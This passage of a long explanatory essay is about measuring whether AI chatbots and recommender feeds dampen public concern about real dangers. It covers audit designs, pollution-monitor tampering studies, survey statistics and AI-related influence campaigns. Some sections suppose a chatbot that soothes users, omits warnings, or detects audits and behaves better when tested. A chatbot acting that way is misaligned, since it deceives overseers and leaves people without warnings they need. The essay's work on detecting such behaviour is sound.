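Twenty topics is a small comparison group. If 11% of ordinary topics had the same problem, a group of 20 would contain no cases about one time in ten. But DeepSeek's answers also kept significantly fewer keywords on the sensitive topics overall, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

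The researchers also looked for subtler changes. They gave R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and compared its answer with R1's. The two answers differed more on topics about Covid-19 and public health, and on those about the environment and rural life, than on the comparison topics. None of the 15 environmental topics had lost all its keywords, so Qiu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek had diluted or deflected those subjects instead. People need warnings about health and the environment, but the researchers did not score whether the answers made any danger look smaller.

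A model may leave part of its reasoning out of its answer for reasons other than censorship. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested whether models disclosed using hints about the answers to exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 was among the models that disclosed this more often, but its suppression rate was still 23.7%. Comparing reasoning with answers also fails when the reasoning is hidden, or when training has removed a subject from both.

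### Audits that could not be repeated

A company can change its recommender at any time, so auditors need to be able to repeat their tests. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat two earlier audits that used simulated users. The code for one was no longer available, and the code for the other lacked essential parts. Their attempt took about nine person-months.

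The earlier audits had found that following a creator did the most to personalise a feed, but in early 2025 watching videos for longer had the strongest effect. TikTok might have changed, or its recommender may never have received the signals that the researchers thought they were testing. When Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows were missing. The same happened with ordinary accounts that used only the website, while actions in the phone app appeared as expected.

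TikTok also banned five of the simulated accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. Different measures of video similarity led to different conclusions from the same data.

Feeds varied a lot by chance, which is the most troubling result for anyone looking for omissions. Two accounts that behaved identically got feeds that were only 10% similar, judging by the videos' hashtags, compared with 35% in the earlier audit. A warning's absence from one feed is therefore weak evidence that the platform suppressed it. Suppose a video about a drug's side effects normally reaches 10% of feeds and a platform cuts this to 5%. An auditor would need to check about 435 feeds before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

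Simulated users also lack the history that real people have. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) had 100 simulated users visit news articles on other sites and then return to YouTube. The recommended videos became slightly more similar to known false claims, but only when the browser allowed tracking. The result is preliminary, but most audits of YouTube have considered only what users watched on YouTube.

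*Why am I seeing this?* (Guidotti, Patania and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to infer from real people's behaviour which recommender shaped it. The method usually identified the right recommender in simulated data about researchers who write papers together. It has not yet been shown to work on a real social network.

### Who can look inside

Outsiders have lost some of the tools they once used. Twitter ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which had shown how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram.

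In the European Union, by contrast, the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society, including risks to public health. Researchers have been able to make these requests since October 2025, and the data could in principle show how often a social network displayed a newspaper's warnings. This right covers only services the European Commission has designated as very large, so it does not automatically extend to chatbots.

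AI companies have started to give some outsiders access voluntarily. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR will publish its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR staff have company equipment and can use internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

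METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. The assessment examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, not what Claude tells the public.

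OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the subjects of the assessments as model alignment (whether models behave as intended), safeguards and monitoring systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that access under the pilot appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

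Transluce's project probably comes closest to addressing dampening. Its staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and other bad behaviour, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A chatbot that soothed people about a real danger might count as manipulative, but reviewing a company's tests doesn't measure what millions of users read. An embedded assessor with a broader remit could look directly for hidden instructions like the one xAI found in Grok's system prompt.

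### An audit for dampening

Dampening lowers responsiveness, so an audit for it has to follow dangers as they change. Auditors could start with 20 dangers that seem to be growing and pair each with a similar one that is stable, such as a spreading disease with one whose case numbers are flat. Every month, specialists who had not seen any chatbot's answers would use original records, such as hospital data, to rate the severity of each danger from 0 to 100. They would also update the list of points a good answer must contain.

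The auditors would then ask several chatbots matching questions about all 40 dangers. They would use accounts that differed in age, location, language and past use, and ask each question many times, sometimes in a calm tone and sometimes in a worried one. Someone would then have to remove names and dates from the answers so that graders could score them without knowing the chatbot, the month or which dangers were growing. The graders would rate how severe each answer made the danger sound, mark every required point as present, weakened, wrong or missing, and record what the answer advised people to do.

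These invented results show how the comparison would work for two chatbots.

| Average severity | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing dangers, specialists' rating | 30 | 60 | +30 |
| Growing dangers, chatbot A | 32 | 55 | +23 |
| Growing dangers, chatbot B | 32 | 38 | +6 |
| Stable dangers, specialists' rating | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Stable dangers, chatbot A | 32 | 31 | −1 |
| Stable dangers, chatbot B | 32 | 31 | −1 |

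Both chatbots became one point gentler about the stable dangers, so the auditors would add that point back. Chatbot A's answers then rose by 24 points while the danger rose by 30, a responsiveness of 0.8. Chatbot B's rose by 7, a responsiveness of about 0.23. The January answers alone would have given no sign of this difference. (This is the responsiveness of the answers, and it would take surveys to find out whether readers' concern followed.)

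Chatbot B's score wouldn't reveal the cause. The company might have told it to play dangers down, or it might have lost access to the sites that reported the new cases. To investigate, auditors could include the latest official figures in some questions. If chatbot B's answers stayed calm even then, missing sources could not be the whole explanation.

### How a test could be fooled

Personalisation could make an audit misleading even if nobody intends it to. A chatbot that remembers past conversations might give a test account a full warning but a gentler one to someone who has often asked it for reassurance. Using varied test accounts helps only if they resemble real users in the ways that change the chatbot's answers, and auditors may not know what those are.

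A system might also behave differently because it, or the company behind it, has recognised the test. A chatbot could then pass every monthly audit and still give weak warnings to the public. TikTok's bans show that platforms can identify at least some simulated users. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists AI models' awareness of being tested among the limits of outside testing.

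Volkswagen did something like this with diesel cars. Its software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution while they ran, but researchers found higher emissions when they measured the exhaust on the road. Auditors could check chatbots in a similar way by comparing the answers given to test accounts with answers that real users donate. But the conversations auditors most need, such as those about a lump or a child's medication, are private, and people may be especially reluctant to donate them.

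## How could we measure whether concern still follows danger?

An audit can measure what people see about a danger, but showing whether their concern still follows the danger requires measuring the danger and the concern separately. Researchers have come close to this for air pollution in China, which many local officials had been understating. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) studied what happened when Chinese cities automated their air monitors. Reported pollution immediately rose by 35% and people searched more for masks and air filters, although the air was no dirtier than before.

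### An overnight rise in reported pollution

Before automation, each city's environmental bureau collected its own readings and sent them to the central government, which didn't validate them. Local officials' promotions depended partly on pollution targets, so they had a reason to leave out the worst hours or report lower numbers. The new system sent readings to the central government in real time, and websites and phone apps published them every hour.

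The researchers found the exact date of the switch in 123 cities with a total of 654 monitoring stations. They compared each station's readings from shortly before and after that date, adjusting for the weather and the time of year. New factories and economic growth change pollution gradually, so they shouldn't cause a jump on the day a city changes its reporting system. Reported PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres wide) jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average reading after the switch. The cities kept their old PM10 equipment, so new instruments can't explain the jump.

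Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, and neither did the American consulates' own monitors in five Chinese cities. Greenstone and colleagues also checked whether officials had chosen convenient dates for the switch. In the 84 cities that switched exactly on the central government's deadline, the jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms.

The old readings were too low, and they also responded less to real pollution than the automated ones did. After automation, the monthly figures varied about 42% more and followed the satellite data more closely. Even a careful reader of the old figures would therefore have reacted too little to a bad month.

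Searches for "anti-haze face masks" on Baidu, China's biggest search engine, tripled after the switch, and searches for air filters rose by 17% to 20%. Both stayed higher for at least the next seven to twelve months. In later sales data, such searches predicted purchases well, so people probably bought more protection too.

The corrected numbers may not have caused all of this. The government launched the new system while also working to inform the public about air pollution, so people may have been responding to the publicity. Searches for filters rose more (26%) in the cities where officials had been underreporting, as we would expect if the corrected numbers mattered. But news coverage may also have grown more in those cities.

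People in Beijing already had reason to doubt the official figures. In 2008 the US embassy began posting hourly readings from its own monitor on Twitter, and these were often higher than the official ones. One day in 2010 the embassy described the air as "Crazy Bad", according to CBS News' *State Department suspends reporting air quality levels staff and families relied on*. Most Chinese cities had no foreign monitor, so their residents couldn't make this comparison.

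### Monitors that went quiet on dirty days

American officials have a similar incentive, because a county that breaks federal air quality standards faces expensive restrictions on industry. State and local governments run the monitors, and each monitor can usually miss up to a quarter of its required readings. In September 2013, a monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, stopped for 13 days while lane closures at the nearby George Washington Bridge caused huge traffic jams. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) blamed an equipment malfunction.

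A single gap in a monitor's data proves little, so Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for a pattern of gaps. Cities issue public alerts when they forecast bad air, so the alerts show when officials expected high readings. The Jersey City monitor normally collected about 88% of its data. On the days of 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, that figure dropped by 28 percentage points, or about a third.

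Mu and colleagues then tested 1,359 monitors across the United States. Many had few alerts or short records, so the researchers repeated each monitor's test with randomly chosen alert dates to see how often an equally large drop would appear by chance. With so many tests at the usual 5% level, about 68 monitors would still look suspicious by chance, so they also used a standard correction that limits the share of false discoveries, and looked at graphs to pick out the monitors with the clearest gaps. The suspicious monitors formed clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. Since the tests ignored location, the clusters suggest that local or state governments had something to do with the gaps.

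EPA officials offered the innocent explanation that agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance before a pollution episode. The researchers replied that, if so, the maintenance had made the monitors miss the pollution peaks. We can't infer anyone's motive from the pattern, but the readings understate the danger either way.

The same test could help find omissions in a feed or chatbot. If a chatbot left out a drug's side effects at random, it would do so about as often when hospitals reported many cases as when they reported few. If it left them out more often when hospitals reported more cases, it would be making people less responsive to the danger.

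Even a complete set of scheduled readings can mislead if polluters know the schedule. Some American air pollution monitors run only every sixth day, on a published timetable. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on the days in between, apparently because polluters cut their emissions when the monitors were running. Anyone who measures dampening should therefore keep the dates unpredictable.

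Greenstone and colleagues had satellite readings that local officials couldn't alter, as did Zou. Mu and colleagues compared officials' pollution alerts with gaps in the officials' own records. To find out whether an AI-run feed or chatbot weakens concern, researchers could combine four methods. They could track concern against an independent index of danger, compare users with people the system didn't reach, release true warnings at random times, and regularly ask users whether a product seems to be persuading or soothing them.

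### Following concern and danger together

Suppose a polling company asks 1,000 people every month whether a particular danger worries them. Separate researchers measure the danger, such as the level of a pollutant or the number of infections, without relying on news or chatbots. They estimate how much concern usually rises when the danger rises, using data from before the suspected influence began. They can then compare the concern they expect each month with the poll results.

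The survey has to start before the suspected influence does. Gallup's polls on smoking began too late to provide such a baseline.

How quickly the survey could reveal a problem depends on sampling error. Researchers usually set their tests so that, when nothing has changed, they give a false alarm 5% of the time. They also usually want 80% power, which means that the test detects a real change of a given size four times in five. To achieve both, the change has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically misses by chance. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% test, and 0.84, for the 80% power.)

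If 40% of people are worried, a survey of 1,000 people has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/1,000), or 1.55 percentage points. The difference between two such surveys has a standard error of 1.55 × √2, or 2.19 points, so researchers need a real change of about 2.8 × 2.19 = 6.1 points to detect it reliably. If concern falls behind its expected level by half a point a month, the two surveys need to be about a year apart for researchers to detect the gap.

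Fitting a line through all the monthly surveys is quicker because it also uses those between the first and last. With ten surveys, the standard error of the monthly trend is about 0.17 points. Multiplying that by 2.8 gives 0.48, just under the half-point drift, so ten surveys over nine months are enough.

A sudden, large loss of responsiveness would be much easier to detect than a slow drift. If a growing danger should raise the share of worried people by 20 points within a few months and it rose by only 5, two surveys would be enough to detect the shortfall. Detecting slow drift with real surveys would take longer than these calculations suggest, because the expected level of concern is an estimate and unrelated news also changes people's answers.

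This comparison shows whether concern has fallen behind the danger, but not why. People may have got used to the danger or become preoccupied with something else.

### People the system didn't reach

A company could test whether a change to its product affected users' concern by withholding the change from a random group. If it updated its chatbot for everyone except 2% of users, the two groups would face the same danger and the same news. A difference in concern too big to be chance would have to come from the update. The company would need to keep the groups separate for months, since a slow effect might not show up in a week.

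The necessary size of each group depends on the effect. When a study measures the effect in SD and has two groups of equal size, each group needs about

n = 2 × 2.8²/d² ≈ 15.7/d²

people, where d is the size of the effect. The number therefore quadruples when the effect is half as large. The table applies this to three effects from the experiments with quiet and rosy chatbots described earlier.

| Effect | Size | People needed in each group |
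|---|---|---|
| Attitude shift after eight weeks with the quiet chatbot | 0.034 SD | 13,600 |
| Rise in how much that chatbot seemed to be "trying to persuade" | 0.128 SD | 960 |
| Shift in views of social media during the rosier chatbot's test | 0.168 SD | 560 |

A company with millions of users could easily find 13,600 people for each group, but independent researchers would struggle. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million registered voters, and 4,423 enrolled. At that rate, enrolling two groups of 13,600 would take about 30 million invitations.

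The effect is easier to detect if researchers also question the same people beforehand. Someone who supported a policy last month will probably support it this month, so earlier answers let researchers remove most of the differences between people that are unrelated to the chatbot. Velez and colleagues had up to six earlier answers from each person about universal basic income. After they adjusted for these and a few other characteristics, their standard error was 0.018 SD with 2,566 people. With that precision, about 2,800 people in each group would be enough to detect the effect of 0.034 SD.

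The researchers had no earlier answers to the question about persuasion. The standard error for that question was 0.046 SD, about what it would have been without any adjustment, so they would still need roughly 1,000 people per group. Measuring the attitude shift therefore takes about three times as many people as measuring the suspicion, instead of 14 times as many. With earlier answers to both questions, the ratio might rise again.

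Without the company's help, outsiders can look for groups whose exposure differs for some other reason, such as a product reaching one country or region before another. The automation study did this by comparing Chinese cities that had to switch by January 2013 with others that switched a year later. Comparing chatbot users with people who have never used one is less reliable, because the two groups probably differ in age, income and how much they worried to begin with.

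### True warnings at random times

Researchers can also test the whole path from a warning to the public's response. For *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (2017), King, Schneer and White persuaded 48 mostly small media outlets to let them choose when some stories would run. In each experiment, two to five outlets wrote articles on a subject such as immigration. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news on that subject, then flipped a coin to choose which week the articles would run.

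The outlets published about three extra articles per experiment. During the week of publication, Twitter users wrote an average of 13,166 extra posts about the broad policy area, equivalent to 62.7% of a normal day's posts. A coin toss determined the week, so other events are unlikely to explain the average difference over many experiments. The effect faded quickly, and visits to the articles fell by about 96% between the first day and the sixth.

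A health agency could do the same with true reminders about carbon monoxide or the side effects of a common drug, randomising only the week it sends them. It would then record how many people saw the reminder on each platform, searched for the subject, asked a chatbot about it or became more worried. If the response shrank over the years on one social network but not on others, investigators would know to examine that network. The agency couldn't ethically use urgent warnings, since people might come to harm while they waited. King and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing stories whose timing made no difference to the outlets.

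National discussion on social media would be too noisy a measure. King and colleagues ran 35 experiments over 18 months, stopping when they had enough to distinguish the effect from zero. To detect that the effect had halved, researchers would need about 560 experiments before the change and another 560 after it. The number quadruples because the difference is half as large, doubles because they would be comparing two uncertain estimates, and doubles again to reach 80% power.

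More direct measures should require fewer reminders. The articles increased posts on their specific subjects by 454% on the first day, a much stronger signal than the change in posts about the broad policy area. The number of people a platform showed each reminder to would probably be an even better measure, but the agency would need the platform's cooperation to get it.

### Asking whether a product soothes

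The fourth and simplest measurement is a regular survey about every major chatbot and feed. It could reuse the question that revealed the quiet chatbot, which asked how far people agreed with the statement "I felt like [our platform] was trying to persuade me." It could also ask whether the product seems to play down risks. A single score would mean little, because some users always suspect bias, but a rise after an update could be informative.

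A large enough survey can detect a slight rise in reports of bias. When the chatbot in the bookshop experiment hid its sales pitch, such reports were about 3.6 percentage points above the baseline of roughly 11%. A survey with about 1,350 people in each group would detect a difference of that size four times in five.

This measurement is likely to fail when the dampening works only by leaving things out, because users see nothing to object to. Users who wanted reassurance may even rate a chatbot more highly for omitting a risk. A low suspicion score therefore doesn't show that people are getting the warnings they need, though a higher score is still a reason to investigate.

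### Checking every month without too many false alarms

Testing survey results every month makes a false alarm more likely than testing once. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, repeated independently every month, has a 46% chance of giving at least one within a year. Waiting several years and testing only once would avoid this, but the warning would come too late. Sequential tests let researchers check the data as they arrive while limiting the overall chance of a false alarm.

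One of the best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which engineers use to notice when a manufacturing process starts to go wrong. It adds up small shortfalls that wouldn't be convincing separately. Each month, researchers calculate how far concern is below its expected level, measured in standard errors, and call this z. They then update a running total, S:

new S = max(0, old S + z − 0.5)

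Subtracting 0.5 stops ordinary noise from accumulating. Because S never goes below zero, a long period of normal results doesn't delay the next alarm. The researchers raise an alarm when S passes a limit they chose in advance, such as 4.

The table uses the earlier example, in which concern falls another half a point behind each month and the standard error is 1.55 points. For simplicity, it assumes that each survey shows the true shortfall exactly.

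| Month | Shortfall in points | Shortfall in standard errors (z) | Running total (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.29 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.61 | 2.52 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.94 | 3.95 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 2.26 | 5.71 |

CUSUM raises an alarm in month 7. A separate test each month would also raise one then, since 2.26 is above 1.96. But when nothing is wrong, the separate tests would give a false alarm about every 40 months on average, compared with about every 28 years for CUSUM. Both methods are faster than the trend, which needs ten surveys, partly because they assume that researchers know the expected level of concern exactly. If researchers have only a rough estimate, CUSUM could keep adding up the error and raise a false alarm.

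Researchers can check a sequential rule on simulated data before relying on it. In the news experiments, King, Schneer and White added one experiment at a time and stopped after three significant results in a row. They then simulated 10,000 sets of data in which the articles had no effect, to see how often this rule would have led them to find one anyway. Pollsters could test their own rule on old surveys from a period when nobody suspected that concern was being dampened.

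A CUSUM alarm only shows that something has changed. If a feed was already weakening concern when the survey began, the researchers would treat the low responsiveness as normal.

### When people are right to worry less

Falling concern may be good news, because the danger may have fallen too. Using the index alongside a comparison with a randomly chosen group that never received a product change helps separate the possible explanations.

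| What has happened | Index of danger | Concern among most users | Concern among users left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger has fallen | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| People have got used to the danger | Steady | Falls | Falls |
| The change to the product dampens concern | Steady | Falls | Steady |
| The index is wrong and people believe it | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Real results would rarely be this neat. Concern can take months to fall after the danger does, and a product could dampen concern while the danger was also falling. Researchers would then have to compare how far concern had fallen in each group.

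The choice of danger index also matters. If people respond to smog by wearing masks, hospital admissions may fall while the pollution stays the same. Researchers who measured danger by hospital admissions would conclude that it had passed and that people could stop worrying, even though worry had kept them out of hospital. Using air monitors to measure the pollution would avoid this mistake.

The first and last rows of the table are identical, so researchers can't tell from surveys alone whether people are really safe or everyone trusts a faulty index. They can only find out by comparing the index with another instrument, as they did with the satellites over China.

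New dangers may have no index. It took decades of deaths to show how harmful cigarettes were, and researchers surveying people's concern in 1930 would have had no good measure of the harm to compare it with. Specialists could rate a new danger from early evidence, but they might get much of their information from the same feeds and chatbots as everyone else. Researchers could also test a system on older dangers that are easy to measure, such as air pollution or flu. A chatbot that weakened concern about those would deserve suspicion on newer subjects too. Passing the test wouldn't rule out a problem, though, because a company might want to play down only one danger.

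### When everyone is exposed

A randomly chosen group left out of an update is a useful comparison only if the update doesn't affect it indirectly. People in that group would still talk to friends who had received the update, and read articles that others had written with the updated chatbot. If this calmed them a little too, the difference between the groups would understate the update's effect.

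Companies could reduce this problem by choosing whole towns at random instead of individuals, since most people's friends live nearby, though national news would still reach every town. People in the same town also resemble one another, so each additional person provides less new information. With 100 people per town, and 2% of the variation in concern coming from differences between towns, the study would need about three times as many people (1 + 99 × 0.02). Detecting an effect of 0.034 SD without earlier answers would then take about 40,500 people in 405 towns for each group.

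If every company's AI had the same tendency and nearly everyone used one, there might be no unexposed group left. Researchers would have to rely on surveys from before that happened, which is another reason to start surveying people early.

### Who runs the instruments

AI could also distort the measurements. Suppose software secretly fills in 30% of an online survey and gives the same mixture of answers however serious the danger becomes. Real people's concern might rise by 0.8 points for each one-point rise in danger, but the survey would show a rise of only 0.56, so researchers would see dampening that didn't exist. If the software's answers instead followed the official figures more closely than people's did, the survey could hide a real loss of responsiveness. An AI interviewer could also calm people down before asking how worried they were. Pollsters could check for these problems by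 surveying some people by post or in person and comparing the answers.

Hiring an outside company to run the instruments doesn't guarantee independence. In 2016, after reports that local officials were still tampering with automated monitors, for example by spraying water near the sensors, China's central government handed the stations to six private firms. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities then became more likely to give other contracts to the firm monitoring them, with the probability rising by 16.6 percentage points from 12.5%. After such contracts, reported levels of fine particles fell by 6% while satellite readings didn't change, according to the paper's slides. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in these cities the side deals undid at least 65% of any improvement from the reform.

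The automated monitors had exposed the earlier underreporting, but within a few years they needed checking too. A survey firm could face a similar conflict of interest if an AI company pays it to measure users' concern and it also hopes to sell the company other services. Paying survey firms from a common fund and rotating them among companies would weaken their incentive to skew the results. Publishing the raw answers, with personal details removed, would also weaken it by letting others look for signs of tampering.

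Independent readings can also stop. In March 2025 the US State Department told its embassies and consulates to stop publishing their air quality data, citing a lack of funds. Root reports in an article for the University of Chicago's energy policy institute that scientists in Southeast Asia had used the Bangkok embassy's monitor to calibrate cheaper sensors across the region, and that campaigners had used its readings to press the Thai government to act. A State Department spokesman told CBS News that the monitors were still running.

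## Is concern about AI being dampened now?

Worry about AI is a natural test case because AI companies run some of the chatbots through which people hear about AI. Americans have become more concerned since 2021, and rival groups are spending millions of dollars to raise or lower that concern. Polls can't show whether concern has kept up with the danger. There is better evidence that warnings are vulnerable at an early stage, when companies learn of incidents and decide when to report them.

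### Six surveys with the same question

Every year since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results up to June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 people. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

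| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–64 | Ages 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between 2022 and 2023. The total has hardly moved since, but only because some groups changed in opposite directions. Concern rose 13 points among people under 30 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Few in the older group became mainly excited, so most of the change was probably towards "equally concerned and excited".

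People aged 50 to 64 did not become more hopeful about jobs, though. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years went from 69% in 2024 to 72% in 2026. Among all adults, it went from 64% to 71%. The pessimism extends beyond the United States. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports a mixture of concern and excitement across 37 countries, with pessimism about jobs and inequality.

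The wording of a question can greatly change the result. An NBC poll found that 70% of American adults were more concerned than excited, according to Huxiu's Chinese commentary *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI?", 2026). If NBC offered no middle answer, that could explain why its figure was higher than Pew's. Pew's figure would also be about 70% if half of the 37% who chose "equally" had called themselves more concerned instead.

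AI became much more capable while Pew's total stayed flat. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR estimates the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Concern rose by two points between Pew's 2025 and 2026 surveys.

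The figures don't establish that responsiveness is low, though it looks that way. METR's measure doesn't measure danger, because a more capable model may be safer or more dangerous than the one it replaces. Pew's question also can't detect growing worry among people who were already more concerned than excited in 2023, because they would give the same answer even if their worry doubled. There is also no obvious unexposed group for comparison.

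The rise in concern rules out the simplest kind of dampening, in which people never become worried, but it doesn't show that they are worried enough or about the right things.

### Who is paying to change people's minds

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, launched a campaign to warn people about AI called Protect What's Human. Its announcement, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026), says the campaign "could spend up to $8 million", starting in five states. Others soon dropped the "up to", and FLI is often said to have spent $8 million. *Protect what's human* (Combs, 2026), a news report, called the campaign an $8 million advertising blitz.

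The advertisements are more about work, family and dignity than technical risks. The announcement also quotes Megan Garcia, who sued an AI chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. According to Huxiu, a public relations firm has been recruiting teachers, builders, veterans and others to post for the campaign, and pays them per post.

The other side has much more money. Build American AI is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. It is affiliated with Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) reports that Build American AI is spending tens of millions of dollars to make voters less worried about data centres, and cites an NBC report that it has $50 million in reserve.

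According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave the super PAC Leading the Future $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI says it has funded neither Leading the Future nor Build American AI. But Build American AI's executive director told Transformer in a text message that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his work. Leading the Future denies this.

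There is good evidence that this network paid people to post, but less evidence that the posts were optimistic about AI. The journalist Taylor Lorenz uncovered a campaign linked to Leading the Future that paid influencers to spread anti-China messages, according to Transformer. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to promote articles about AI. Most did not disclose any payment, but one post was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI.

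Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies, but its evidence can be checked. The influencers' links briefly passed through a tracking address that the marketing company Urban Legend appears to use to count clicks. The investigation found at least two dozen AI-related campaigns, which most often claimed that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" and that the Trump administration was right about China and chips. Only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI.

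Like the Chinese government's cheerleading posts, these themes give people something else to think about, and few of them amount to a claim that AI is safe. Some election advertisements work similarly. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", and another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Voters who saw either one would have had little reason to suspect that an AI super PAC had funded it.

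### A fake reporter and a fake doomer

Some of the activity involved invented people. In April 2026 an advocate for AI regulation received an interview request from "Michael Chen", supposedly a reporter for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* reports that nobody could find a reporter of that name at the site, and that a detection program classed 69% of the site's 94 articles as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so.

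Such programs can make mistakes, but the site's own code supported the result. The code included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a field for background information for the AI to use when writing. An automated reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 stories as needing revision, but the site had published them anyway.

The investigation found links between the site and Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works with the super PAC Leading the Future. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the super PAC replied that a vendor had used the site without the PAC's knowledge and that it had stopped working with that vendor.

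Obsolete also describes two X accounts that Lorenz and the Midas Project's Tyler Johnston connected to Build American AI. One was called "Doomers are dumb". The other, "John Doomer", appeared to be on the opposite side and used violent language. Transformer reports that Build American AI admitted an outside vendor had run several anonymous accounts.

An account that threatens violence over AI can make worried people look dangerous, even though it hardly makes the technology sound safe. Others may then keep their worries to themselves, and people who see nobody else worried may stay calm too, as in the smoke experiment.

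Covert campaigns have also tried to increase alarm, including the China-linked accounts that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) found no evidence that this campaign spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. OpenAI needs data centres and might gain from portraying people who oppose them as foreign agents, so its finding of little reach is more credible than a finding of wide reach would have been.

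These investigations show that people are trying to influence concern about AI, but they don't measure whether anyone's concern changed. Ecarma reports that majorities of both Republican and Democratic voters oppose the boom in data centre construction. The advertising has not persuaded them, though opposition might have been stronger without it.

### Is this the tobacco strategy again?

Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, argues that AI companies are knowingly misleading the public, as tobacco companies did. Guest's best evidence is about research funding. Technology companies fund researchers and institutes, and Guest says the resulting conflicts of interest often go unmentioned, especially in mainstream coverage. Readers may then mistake company-funded researchers for independent experts.

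This is a real similarity, but funding alone doesn't show that companies are hiding what they know. Historians could prove that tobacco companies did so because they had the companies' internal memos. Guest's argument rests mainly on conflicts of interest and the record of other industries.

Some people at AI companies also warn the public in a way that tobacco executives never did. Huxiu reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance that out-of-control superintelligence would destroy human civilisation within ten years. He added that the risks from models already in use were manageable.

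Mulgan (2026) argues in *The AI distraction machine* that such warnings can be a distraction. In this view, technology companies talk about the end of humanity while journalists and politicians neglect facial recognition, targeted advertising and copyright. Total concern about AI could then rise while concern about a particular harm fell.

Mulgan's best evidence is that many technology leaders call for regulation in public while their firms lobby against it in private. The industry spent an estimated $40 million or more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. This is good evidence that companies want weaker rules, but it doesn't show that executives talk about extinction in order to get them. Many people who warn of extinction also want strict laws now.

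News coverage doesn't fit the distraction theory well either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos) examined 31,252 articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Among the articles that described harms, the most common category was socioeconomic and environmental risk, such as lost jobs. So coverage of extinction risk had not displaced coverage of everyday harms, at least by 2024 and in articles that were free to read.

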